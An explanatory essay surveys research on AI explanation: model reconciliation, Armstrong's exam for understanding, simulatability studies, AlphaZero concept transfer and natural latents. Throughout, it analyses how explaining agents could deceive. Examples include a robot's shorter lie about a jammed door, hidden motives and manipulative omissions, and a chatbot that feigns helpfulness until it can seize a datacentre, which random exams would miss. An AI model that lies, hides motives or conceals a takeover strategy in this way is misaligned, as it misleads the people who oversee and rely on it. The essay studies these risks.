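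In the other study, 27 people played the commander. They earned points for correctly judging whether the robot's route was the best one or merely workable, and they could give up a few points to get an explanation. Those who asked for one overwhelmingly judged correctly, and most players strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. But all the explanations were true, so the study does not show whether players would have noticed a false one.

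Players also asked for an explanation in about a third of the cases where the route was already the best on their own map. Model reconciliation offers no explanation in these cases, because it assumes that anyone with the right model can work out the best plan.

### The same search without the honesty condition

The third condition keeps the robot honest, since R is what the robot believes, but its explanations are true only if R is correct. Chakraborti and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a planner without this condition could deceive people with explanations it knows are false.

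In the hospital, the unrestricted search could return "the west door is jammed". This is false, but it rules out all three shorter routes at once, so the robot needs one change instead of two. The unrestricted search includes every honest explanation, so its shortest result is never longer than the shortest honest one. A robot that only minimises length will lie whenever a lie is shorter than every honest explanation.

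*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book about this line of research, observes that liars have far more models to search, so telling the truth may be computationally easier. If the commander's model contains 40 yes-or-no facts, there are about a trillion possible models instead of 32. But this offers little protection against lying, because a search that starts with single changes would find the jammed door within 40 attempts.

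The lie also makes later decisions worse. If a digger clears the north corridor, a commander who knew about the rubble can start using the three-minute route, but one who believes the door is jammed will keep sending people the long way round.

A stronger form of monotonicity would remove the incentive to lie by requiring an explanation to hold up after every later correction, including corrections of what the robot itself said. If an explanation containing a lie meets this requirement, the plan must still look best after somebody corrects the lie. The true statements were therefore enough on their own, so the smallest explanation that meets the requirement never contains a lie. An explanation that relies on the lie "The west door is jammed" fails as soon as someone opens the door. The stronger requirement makes the explanation two statements longer, and the robot can still leave out anything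 that doesn't affect its plan.

### What people accepted

A machine might also lie for the listener's own good. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to make the user eat healthily. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, asked 147 people to imagine a search-and-rescue team in which misleading a teammate would help the team. One group imagined misleading a human teammate, one judged a robot that misled a human, and one imagined misleading a robot. They considered three tricks:

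- falsely reporting that an area has already been searched, so that the teammate goes elsewhere
- saying that a door is blocked, because listing all the real piles of rubble would take longer
- blocking a teammate's path without a word, so that the teammate has to unlock a door that the participant needs

Each group split between approval and disapproval of the false report, and it made little difference whether the teammate would find out. Participants were more receptive to the white lie about the door, and about 60% of those with a robot teammate approved of it. When participants heard that the teammate would probably find out, only those in the group with a robot teammate still approved. Blocking the path got a mixed response when the teammate was human and about 60% approval when it was a robot. Overall, participants judged robots and humans similarly for misleading a human.

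Participants were happiest when told that the left and right blocks of the building are not connected in the upper part of the map. Only 15% of those with a human teammate objected. The statement was true, but *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* notes that one could still call it a kind of lie, because the speaker had not used it when planning.

These answers are weak evidence that people would accept being lied to. Nobody in the study was lied to, and the questions stipulated that each trick would help the team. A real commander has no such guarantee, because the robot's sensors may be faulty or it may have overlooked something. The book suggests that people could judge a lie that goes wrong more harshly than an honest mistake.

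Medicine has a longer history of well-meant deception. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, an earlier version of the paper, cite a Hippocratic instruction to doctors to conceal most things from their patients. Support for this has fallen greatly. In Chester v Afshar (2004), a court held a surgeon responsible for not mentioning a 1–2% risk of paralysis, and the patient did not have to prove that she would have refused the operation. Chakraborti and Kambhampati doubt that the comparison with medicine justifies lying by machines. Doctors and patients share an understanding that treatment should restore the patient's independence, but people generally have no such understanding with a machine.

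### Agreement without understanding

Even an honest explanation can leave the listener wrong about what matters most. The robot's two corrections do not mention the smoke in the east wing, which is what the commander most needs to know about if she is about to send paramedics after the robot. The monotonic explanation omits it too, because smoke never affects which route is best for the robot. Model reconciliation depends only on whether the commander agrees with the robot's plan, whereas the decision-based score of Harding and colleagues depends on what she does next and would therefore favour mentioning the smoke.

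The robot can hide a motive in the same way. Suppose an insurer has told it to film the damage in the east wing, so it would have gone that way even if the north corridor had been clear. Goals are part of a planning model, so this is another difference the robot could correct. But the rubble already makes the east wing look like the best way to the casualty, so the smallest explanation leaves out the insurer.

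The two corrections also work only because the commander wrongly believes that the fire door is locked. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* notes that relying on a listener's false beliefs could be regarded as lying by omission. When several explanations tie for smallest, the definition also allows a speaker to pick whichever one serves its own interests, although *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value formally equivalent explanations differently.

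The definition is too strict for teachers. A physics teacher who presents the Bohr model moves the pupils towards a model that the teacher does not hold, which violates the third condition. Dropping that condition would allow the lesson, but it would also allow the lie about the jammed door. The commander also cannot check the condition herself. She can confirm only that the plan looks best once she accepts the corrections, and that is true whether the explanation is honest or a lie.

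Listeners may also change more of their model than the speaker intended. *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (2024) describes an experiment in which people were given an explanation for an inconsistency, supposedly from a trustworthy source, and said how they would revise their beliefs. In one type of problem, 96% of responses changed more than necessary. A commander who hears about two blocked corridors might similarly conclude that the whole west side has collapsed and call off the search there.

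### When the speaker is unsure or mistaken

The original algorithm takes the listener's model as given, but a real speaker has to estimate it. *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (2020) uses the example of Mary, who wants to explain to Bob that the floor is wet because it rained and the roof has a hole. Bob already knows about the hole. If Mary forgets this, she tells him more than he needs. If she confuses him with someone who knows only about the rain, she mentions only the hole and he learns nothing new.

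One solution, which *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) includes in its overview of the field, is to give an explanation that works for every model the listener might have. A robot that does not know whether the commander thinks the fire door is locked should mention all three piles of rubble. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) instead assigns probabilities to what the listener might believe, but still treats the speaker's knowledge as the ground truth.

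Systems that use large language models can do without a formal model of the listener. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built such a system for a robot arm on a wheelchair. When the user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model compares the question with the robot's model of the world. It checks whether the robot recognises the object and can see it, and whether something else has to happen first. The user can then correct the robot's model, for example by saying that a drawer is closed when the model lists it as open, and the system updates it.

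The researchers tested this on 40 recorded or staged situations, running each three times. The system correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 79% of failures caused by an unmet precondition. The second figure rose to 92% when they added a dictionary of unusual names, because the language model had sometimes mistaken a cabinet listed under its IKEA product name for an IKEA bag. A language model that saw only the camera image did considerably worse. The tests measured whether the explanations matched the expected answers, but not whether they helped people, which Besch and colleagues leave to a future user study.

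*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) rejects modeling the listener, arguing that such a model would rest on an "unverifiable estimate", so one could judge the system's output only by making further assumptions. It proposes reconciling reports about the state of the task and recording the source of each piece of information. This is easier to check, but a correct record of the task does not show which parts a particular listener has misunderstood.

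Other systems let the listener correct the speaker. RADAR, a planning assistant described in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, proposed that a fire commander alert the fire chief before sending either rescuers or large engines. The commander accepted this step for the rescuers but rejected it for the engines, and RADAR produced a new plan. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) extends this to a dialogue that either side can start and that may change both models. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) gives a formal account that separates what is true from what the agent knows, so it covers agents with false beliefs.

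This helps when the listener has information of her own. The wheelchair user can see the drawer, and the fire commander knows the procedures. But the hospital commander cannot see the corridors, so she has no better grounds for rejecting the explanation about the jammed door than the one about the rubble.

### Explaining the steps of an argument

People who have the right model may still need help with the reasoning, like the players who could not tell that a route was the best on their own map. In *Tailoring Explanations Through Conversation*, Luo, Studer and Dastani describe such listeners with justification logic, which represents an agent's reasons for a claim as well as the claim. An explanation is a tree that leads from hypotheses to a conclusion in one or more steps. To follow a step from A to B, the listener needs a justification t for A and a justification d for "if A, then B". She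 combines them into d·t, a justification for B. If she lacks either, a placeholder marks the gap. She understands the explanation when no placeholders remain.

For example, a chatbot tells a sick user to drink more water because illness can cause fluid loss. The user replies that she knows she is sick but does not see how that leads to fluid loss. The chatbot judges that explaining this step would be too complicated, so it says instead that being sick can make her thirsty, and that she should therefore drink more. She understands both steps. In general, the speaker chooses the explanation with the fewest parts that the listener might be unable to justify, and breaks ties by choosing the one with fewer steps. Luo and colleagues prove that the conversation ends with the listener able to justify the claim, as long as the speaker knows an explanation that the listener can understand.

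The proof does not cover lies, because the speaker may offer only what it can itself justify, and in this logic a justification without gaps guarantees that the claim is true. Luo and colleagues also separate understanding an explanation from accepting it. For example, a police officer can understand that a driver was speeding to get to a party without accepting that as a reason. They also assume that the listener is right about which steps she understands, although a listener who only thought she understood would end the conversation at the same point.

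## Testing understanding with an exam

People often think they have understood something when they haven't, which is one reason schools set exams. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong proposed rewarding an AI system according to how well its listener does on an exam. On this view, an explanation succeeds if the listener can then answer new questions about the subject.

Armstrong's post *True understanding comes from passing exams* begins by noting that getting the truth out of an AI is not hard in principle, since the AI can report some formal property of its model. But a true statement may mislead the listener or mean nothing to them. "This strategy will reduce cancer" could be true because the strategy kills everyone. A forecast about the ratio of two obscure proteins could be true and still tell even an expert very little. Armstrong accepts that exams do not measure everything, but he doubts that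 people have understood a subject if they can't answer any new questions about it.

### Two AIs and a surprise question

The design uses two AIs. One is the speaker. Armstrong compares the other to an exam invigilator, who clarifies the questions on the sheet. The exam goes as follows:

1. Both AIs start with the same prior, P, about some subject.
2. The designers fix a very large set of yes-or-no questions. Under P, each has close to a 50% chance of the answer "yes". The set also contains the negation of every question.
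3. The speaker receives new evidence, updates to a posterior, P′, and explains what it has learnt to the listener.
4. The listener leaves the speaker, and a random draw picks one question from the set.
5. The invigilator, which knows P but not P′, puts the question into words the listener is likely to understand. It cannot see, hear or talk to the listener.
6. The listener answers yes or no. Both AIs earn a reward if the answer is right, at least by the speaker's own estimate P′.

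Suppose P is last night's forecast for the harbour and the new evidence is this morning's reports from ships and weather stations. One question might be whether the wind at the north pier will exceed 14 knots at three o'clock, which P gives an even chance. Its negation is whether it will stay at or below 14 knots. Comparing every pair of 45,000 such forecasts would give about a billion questions.

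Each feature of the design blocks a particular way of cheating.

| Feature | Cheat that it blocks |
|---|---|
| The set of questions is huge | The speaker has the listener memorise the answers |
| The draw comes after the explanation | The speaker tells the listener the one answer that matters |
| The invigilator does not know P′ | The invigilator gives the answer away in its wording |
| The invigilator has no contact with the listener | The invigilator finds out what the speaker said, works out the answer and passes it on |
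| Each question is close to 50-50 under P | The speaker explains nothing, and the invigilator hints at whatever was likely anyway |
| The set contains every negation | The speaker tells the listener always to answer "no" |
| The exam comes as a surprise | The speaker explains properly only when it expects an exam |

The negations are necessary because questions that were evenly balanced under P can all be likely to have the same answer under P′. If a gale is coming, the wind will exceed most of the speeds in the questions, and a listener could do well by always answering "yes". With the negations included, exactly half the answers are "yes" whatever the weather, so always answering "yes" scores 50%.

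Memorising answers hardly helps when the set is large. Suppose the listener learns 1,000 answers out of a billion and guesses the rest. The draw picks one of the memorised questions with a probability of one in a million, so the expected score is:

0.000001 × 1 + 0.999999 × 0.5 = 0.5000005

Each answer also gives the answer to the question's negation, which raises the score to 0.500001. The same effort would earn full marks in an exam with only 2,000 questions. To score 60% on the large exam this way, the listener would have to memorize 100 million answers and apply them to the negations too. At one answer a second, without sleep, that would take more than three years. A listener who learns that a cold front will arrive around noon can work out many of the answers without memorizing them.

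Holding an exam after every conversation would be tedious, so Armstrong holds one only with a small probability, ε. Suppose ε is 1 in 1,000 and a good explanation raises the chance of a right answer from 0.5 to 0.9. Explaining well then earns the speaker an average of 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004 extra passes per conversation. That is enough to motivate Armstrong's speaker, which has no other reward. But a harbour assistant that also earns a mooring fee whenever the sailor stays ashore would keep misleading the sailor unless a pass was worth more than 2,500 fees.

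This exam can test explanations of things that no human knows, because the speaker's posterior P′ determines which answers are right. The exam works only if P′ is what the speaker believes, since a speaker that could choose its own P′ would choose one that is easy to teach.

### Understanding the important facts

The exam is so large that memorising answers is useless, but its size also lets a speaker do well while leaving out what the listener most needs to know. Suppose 1,000 of the billion questions depend on the weather ship's report of clear skies. If the assistant withholds the report, the sailor's expected score falls by at most one in a million.

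In *Understanding the important facts*, Armstrong (2017) points out that the exam gives as much credit for understanding many variables that people don't care about, such as air pressure in Antarctica, as for knowing whether there are free humans. He calls a statement accuracy-increasing if hearing it would improve the listener's understanding. He proposes that a person understands the important facts about a real or imagined world if no short accuracy-increasing statement would radically change their assessment of how good that world is.

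For example, suppose an AI describes a future and the listener rates it 9 out of 10. The AI then says it forgot to mention that everyone in that future is under the influence of brain slugs. The listener's rating drops to 1, which shows that the listener had not understood the important facts.

But a speaker can also present a harmless fact in the worst possible light. Perhaps "brain slugs" are a popular kind of hat in which people store backup memories. Hearing this would take the rating back to 9, so the first impression was right after all. Armstrong therefore amends the definition. If V(K) is the listener's rating given what they know, K, the two versions are:

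- **Original:** No short accuracy-increasing statement s makes V(K + s) very different from V(K).
- **Amended:** If some s does, there are further accuracy-increasing statements t that bring V(K + s + t) back close to V(K).

Both versions give the right result for the sailor who has heard only about the barometer. The ship's report would turn sailing from a bad idea into a good one, and the assistant knows nothing else that would reverse this. So the sailor does not yet understand the important facts, no matter how well they would do in the exam.

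But the amended version is too lenient. Suppose the slugs are real parasites that control people. The AI could add that their hosts are never depressed, that crime has disappeared and that nobody has complained. If these statements are true and bring the rating back to 9, a listener who has never heard of the slugs counts as understanding the important facts. The definition would need a rule for which further statements may count, and Armstrong's post does not give one.

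### Passing without understanding

A commenter on *True understanding comes from passing exams* suggested a way to cheat. The speaker could compress its advice into a short coded string and teach the listener to memorise it using a memory palace, which means picturing objects in a familiar building. The invigilator would then translate a question about protein ratios into "Is the third object in the memory palace a warm colour?" Armstrong had first replied that the invigilator gets no information from the listener, but it doesn't need any because the listener carries the code.

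In the harbour example, the sailor could pass the exam by remembering a single colour. If a storm is coming, the assistant tells the sailor to remember red, and otherwise blue. Suppose the question drawn is whether waves at the north pier will pass a stated height, and the invigilator knows from P that they will only if there is a storm. It asks, "Is your colour red?" The sailor answers correctly without learning anything about the weather.

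Armstrong conceded that this could work if the listener was able and willing to use a memory palace. He called it brittle because both AIs need to know the exact sequence. He suggested that making them less certain about each other might break it, for example by pairing the speaker with an invigilator from another developer. He left open whether memorised codes would do better than something like real understanding when there are more than a billion questions.

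The same commenter found it hard to think of suitable questions. The designers must be able to generate them mechanically in huge numbers, people must be unable to understand them on their own, and the invigilator must be able to make them understandable. A question about the 2,356th parameter of a physical system after 746.892 units of time meets the first two conditions, but it is hard to see how anyone could make it understandable. The harbour questions are already understandable, so they hardly need an invigilator. Armstrong says the AI could answer such questions directly.

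A third AI could also be added to choose better questions. It would earn a reward when the speaker can answer a question but the listener gets it wrong, provided the question is evenly balanced under P. It would find gaps in the explanation but also favour questions that nobody could have explained.

Another difficulty is that the two AIs must share a prior and differ only by a known piece of evidence. In simple cases, the designers can save a copy of the speaker before it reads the new evidence and use the copy as the invigilator. But if the speaker learnt chemistry before English, an exam on chemistry needs an invigilator that knows English but no chemistry, and the speaker was never in that state. The difficulty of building the exam does not make the definition wrong.

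The commenter also assumed that a separate safeguard would stop the AI from altering the listener's mind in some terrible way. The exam itself would not, since a drug that improved the sailor's memory but ruined the rest of their life would still raise the speaker's reward.

The exam can even reward false statements. Armstrong wonders whether an AI should correct for people's biases by saying something inaccurate that leaves them with a more accurate impression. For example, the sailor who updates only half as far as the ship's report warrants puts the probability of a storm at 0.43 instead of 0.2. If the assistant falsely says that the ship has ruled out a storm, the sailor ends at 0.33, which is closer to 0.2. An exam precise enough to detect this difference would reward the false statement.

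Many other lies would lower the speaker's score. A hospital commander who believes the lie that the west door is jammed will give wrong answers about the door and the corridors behind it. The physics teacher who presents the Bohr model would pass if the pupils answer more questions correctly with the model than without it.

### Predicting a system from its explanations

Researchers on explainable AI have long used a simpler exam, which tests how well an observer can predict an AI system's outputs. The better the observer can predict them, the more "simulatable" the system is. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a typical version. A predictor, either a person or another model, sees a question, the system's answer and a new question, and predicts how the system will answer the new one. The predictor then tries again, this time also seeing the system's explanation of its original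 answer. The explanation is useful if it makes the predictions more accurate.

Early results were discouraging. Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) collected 2,166 responses from people in 39 such tests of several explanation methods and measured how much participants' accuracy changed. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could alter examples and watch how the system's predictions and explanations changed, but they predicted its answers on new examples only slightly better than chance, and explanations did not help. This was true even for linear models, which add up a weight for each word and which researchers usually consider easy to interpret.

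The test also has a loophole when the exam question is the one that the system has just explained. "The answer is B because B fits best" makes the answer perfectly predictable and explains nothing. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to correct for this. They said that an explanation leaks if the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone, without seeing the question. Most good explanations leak, so throwing them all out would be a mistake. Instead, the researchers calculated the gain in accuracy separately for explanations that leak and those that don't, and gave the two groups equal weight:

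adjusted score = ½ × (average gain when leaking) + ½ × (average gain when not leaking)

Suppose 90 out of 100 explanations leak. Accuracy rises from 60% to 100% on those 90 and falls from 60% to 40% on the other 10. The ordinary average gain is 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 20 = 34 points, but the adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is ½ × 40 − ½ × 20 = 10 points.

The correction changed the ranking. The main experiments used a language model as the observer. On a set of common-sense questions, it predicted people's answers 90% of the time when given their explanations, and one model's answers 92% of the time when given that model's. After the correction, the human explanations scored 14.7 points and the model's scored −1.3, which was indistinguishable from zero. Crowd workers who rated the explanations did not make this correction, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether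 the explanation gave the answer away.

Hase and colleagues also trained models to make their answers predictable while penalising leakage, which is similar to Armstrong's setup in which speaker and observer share a goal. With one training method, leakage in one model's explanations fell from 86% to 75%, but only one of four changes in the adjusted score was statistically significant. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) repeats a criticism that very frequent leakage can stop the averaging from working. In one of Hase and colleagues' two datasets, about 97% of human explanations leaked, so half of the adjusted score came from the remaining 3%.

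### Questions about other cases

An explanation that only restates the answer doesn't help a listener on an exam about a different case. If a language model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a listener would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce counterfactual simulatability, which measures how well an explanation lets people infer a model's answers to related questions. The paper's main measure, precision, is the share of those inferences that match the model's actual answers, counting only questions that the explanation seemed to settle.

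GPT-4 said that it might be hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether pork belly was hard to find there, it answered "no". Although the explanation was factually sound, it gave a wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

On yes-or-no questions of this kind, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers made a model defend an answer it had not chosen, precision fell to 38%, which suggests that the test can detect bad explanations. But the researchers did not measure how well people would have predicted the answers without any explanation, so these scores do not show that the explanations helped.

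Precision also had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (0.01, compared with 0.39 between different people's plausibility ratings). Chen and colleagues concluded that training on human approval may not produce explanations that let people predict a model's behaviour. The result supports the worry that such training rewards answers that only make people feel well informed.

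Tests of this kind work best with short, fixed answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends them to longer texts. If a model explains that a news summary should include the key event, a reader can infer that its summary of a report on the 2024 Paris Olympics will mention the opening ceremony, but cannot predict the wording. Chen and colleagues had suggested showing people the model's real output among fakes and asking them to pick it out.

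Two studies in 2026 added a condition without explanations, which earlier studies lacked. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether explanations from GPT-4, by then an old model, helped 28 people predict its answers to follow-up questions. People predicted correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

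The participants' notes show how this can happen. They did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up question. In other cases, they changed a correct prediction because of a detail that sounded relevant. After one explanation compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, a participant wrongly predicted that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic.

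Language models improved far more than people did on the same kind of exam. A stronger model improved by about 15 percentage points on average, and a weaker one by about 30. Part of the gap may be because the models were allowed not to guess, while people were not. On the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a much larger study, with 18 models that included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5. A model might say whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Five other models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in at most two respects, such as age and blood pressure. Most of the 7,000 pairs came from real records, so the comparisons were realistic. The researchers divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

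normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, the normalised gain is 0.1 / 0.3, or about 33%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them.

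One of the misleading explanations concerned a driverless car that would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas like this one, with a normalised gain of 6%, compared with 43% for diagnosing diabetes.

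Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were slightly more useful, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the workings of the model being explained. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes how the model reached its answer.

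The study shows that recent explanations contain useful information on average. No people took the exam, so it does not show that people can use that information, and Hong and Roth's participants gained very little. The models also had no clear reason to hide anything. Mayne and colleagues leave open how explanations from a model trying to conceal its reasoning would score.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

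Predicting an AI's answers is different from learning what it knows. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess, plays far better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in the program that were new to human players and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

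The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction, v, in the space of the network's internal activity. To find such directions, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with sequences that it had considered and rejected. If z⁺ is the activity at some point in the preferred sequence and z⁻ the activity at the same point in a rejected one, a concept that AlphaZero was trying to promote has to satisfy:

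v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Many directions meet this condition, so the method looks for one whose entries are mostly zero. For a concept that AlphaZero was trying to avoid, the inequality is reversed.

The researchers then tested whether an AI student could learn each candidate concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished program in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games did not represent them consistently better than human games did.

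The grandmasters' exam had three phases. They first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Then they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but no words or labels identifying the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
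|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the opposing king, so White can give up the queen later in AlphaZero's line and still come out better. Without the advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

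This is the closest of these experiments to Armstrong's exam. The speaker knew more than the listeners, the questions were new to them, and the speaker judged which answers were right. But only four grandmasters took part, and there was no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have just primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves, though they think this is less likely with players who routinely look for such moves anyway. The AI students did have a control, so the evidence that the concepts can be taught is stronger for them than for the grandmasters.

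### Knowing how and knowing why

The grandmasters learnt to find some of AlphaZero's moves without hearing why they worked. *Procedural vs. Causal Understanding*, a post on explaining the strategies that AI systems learn, distinguishes knowing how to carry out a strategy (procedural understanding) from knowing why it works (causal understanding). Most people who take ibuprofen, for example, know how to use it for pain but not why it works.

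The post proposes judging an explanation by whether it would help a human or another AI solve a wide range of unseen problems without further help. This tests procedural understanding directly, but causal understanding is harder to test because nobody can see whether the reason an AI gives is its real reason. The post argues that a sufficiently detailed procedure will usually reveal the reason as well. For example, a chess novice can memorise an opening, but needs to know why it works to adapt when the opponent plays an unexpected move.

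In the post's main example, a chatbot answers questions in a friendly and helpful way so that its overseers will relax until it can take over the datacentre. Describing its strategy as being friendly and helpful seems a good explanation, and somebody who followed that description would reproduce almost everything the chatbot does. A complete procedure would also have to include that the chatbot attempts a takeover if the overseers grant certain permissions.

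An exam will reveal the missing instruction only if it includes a case where the chatbot has those permissions. If the chatbot has them in one case in a million, a student who has learnt only "be friendly and helpful" will get the other 999,999 right. Random questions work well for catching a listener who has memorised answers, but they are unlikely to expose a speaker who hides one rare and dangerous exception. Somebody would have to search for the exception deliberately, and may not know what to look for.

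The post mentions two further limits. An AI may have learnt a strategy without understanding why it works, in which case it has no causal explanation to give. And the strategies of a superintelligent AI may be too complex for people to follow at all, although the author is not confident that this will happen in practice.

### Accurate beliefs and manipulation

Passing a well-designed exam shows that the listener's beliefs about the subject are mostly accurate, or at least that they match the speaker's. This rules out manipulation that depends on widespread false beliefs, but not manipulation that leaves the listener's beliefs accurate.

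Suppose the thatcher teaches the neighbour everything about thatch, drought and fire, and she answers every question correctly. If the thatcher also charms her into valuing her roof more than her safety, the exam will not show it. She would get the same mark if an honest fire officer had taught her the same facts and then let her decide.

Adding questions about her choice would not solve this. "Will thatch burn in a drought?" has an answer in P′, but the right answer to "Should you keep your roof?" depends on whether the designers go by her old wishes or her new ones. Armstrong's definition of the important facts has the same problem because it relies on the listener's own assessment. He has since come to doubt that anyone can define explanation free of manipulation without settling questions about human values.

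## Explaining across different concepts, and whether the speaker reports what it believes

The exam question about thatch and drought works only because the neighbour and the thatcher both have concepts of thatch and drought. Most of the definitions so far assume shared concepts like these. The robot and the commander disagree about where the rubble is, but both think in terms of corridors and doors. An AI system that learnt from data, however, may use variables that nobody chose and that match no human word. An agent's ontology is the set of concepts or variables in which it describes the world, and researchers call a difference between two agents' ontologies an ontology mismatch.

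*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives examples of how an AI's concepts might differ from a person's. People might think about solid objects where an AI thinks about atoms. An AI might also forecast the long run using principles of sociology that don't refer to any individual's beliefs. Christiano, Cotra and Xu worried most about messier mismatches, in which the AI's workings contain nothing a person would recognise as a concept.

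When the speaker and listener have different concepts, the listener's terms may not be able to express the speaker's concept at all. Even if they can, the speaker might report whatever the listener would accept rather than what it believes.

### Concepts that two agents are bound to share

A latent variable is a quantity that an agent does not observe directly and must infer, such as the bias of a coin. Two agents can make exactly the same predictions using different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of the other's. They note that people's concepts match well in practice. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before hearing it.

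Suppose somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. Call the two batches X₁ and X₂ and the latent variable Λ. Wentworth and Lorell's answer rests on two conditions:

- **Mediation.** For someone who knows Λ, neither batch gives any further information about the other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Each batch is enough on its own to work out Λ: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

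A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The coin's bias, suitably rounded, nearly meets them. Someone who knows the coin lands heads 70% of the time learns almost nothing about the second batch from seeing the first, and both batches give nearly the same estimate of the bias.

Some other variables meet only one condition. We can usually learn from either batch which side the coin favours, but that side does not mediate between the batches. Even if we know the coin favours heads, seeing 90% heads in the first batch still helps us predict about 90% heads in the second. The bias and the year on the coin together do mediate, but we cannot learn the year from any number of flips.

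The theorem concerns two agents who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and who each use a latent variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂. The first agent can be sure its latent variable is a function of the second agent's, whichever mediating variable the second agent uses, if and only if the first agent's variable is a natural latent.

A natural latent is enough because only the second agent's latent variables connect the two batches in its model, so they must contain all the information the batches share. A redundant variable is shared information, so the second agent's latent variables determine it. A natural latent is also necessary, because the second agent could use the first batch, X₁, as its latent variable. X₁ trivially mediates, so the guarantee has to cover this case, which means that X₁ alone must determine the first agent's variable. The same argument applies to X₂,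 and the two results together are the redundancy condition.

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. They calculate how well the coin's bias determines which side came up more often in the first batch, when every bias is equally likely beforehand. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, mostly because of coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The theorem then gives an upper limit on the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the bias:

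mediation error + 2 × redundancy error = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

The temperature of a gas is a similar case. Any small region gives nearly the same reading, and once you know the temperature, the details of one region give almost no information about a distant one. An AI could model the gas in a completely unfamiliar way, but if its variables account for everything distant regions have in common, they determine the temperature.

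### Concepts that come with no guarantee

Low air pressure in the harbour fails the redundancy condition. Pressure mediates between whether the barometer falls (X₁) and whether a storm comes (X₂), but knowing that a day is calm does not determine the pressure, which is low on 10 of the 80 calm days. A sailor who has never heard of air pressure can make the same forecasts using only the concept of a storm on its way. That concept does not determine the pressure, so the assistant cannot translate "the pressure is low" into it. The assistant could point to the barometer's needle, which falls exactly when the pressure is low, but pointing does not help with a latent variable that depends on thousands of measurements at once.

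No other variable would do better here. An exact natural latent exists only if a quantity that can be determined from either observation alone accounts for the whole connection between the two. In the harbour, any such quantity must be the same every day, so it can't account for any of that connection.

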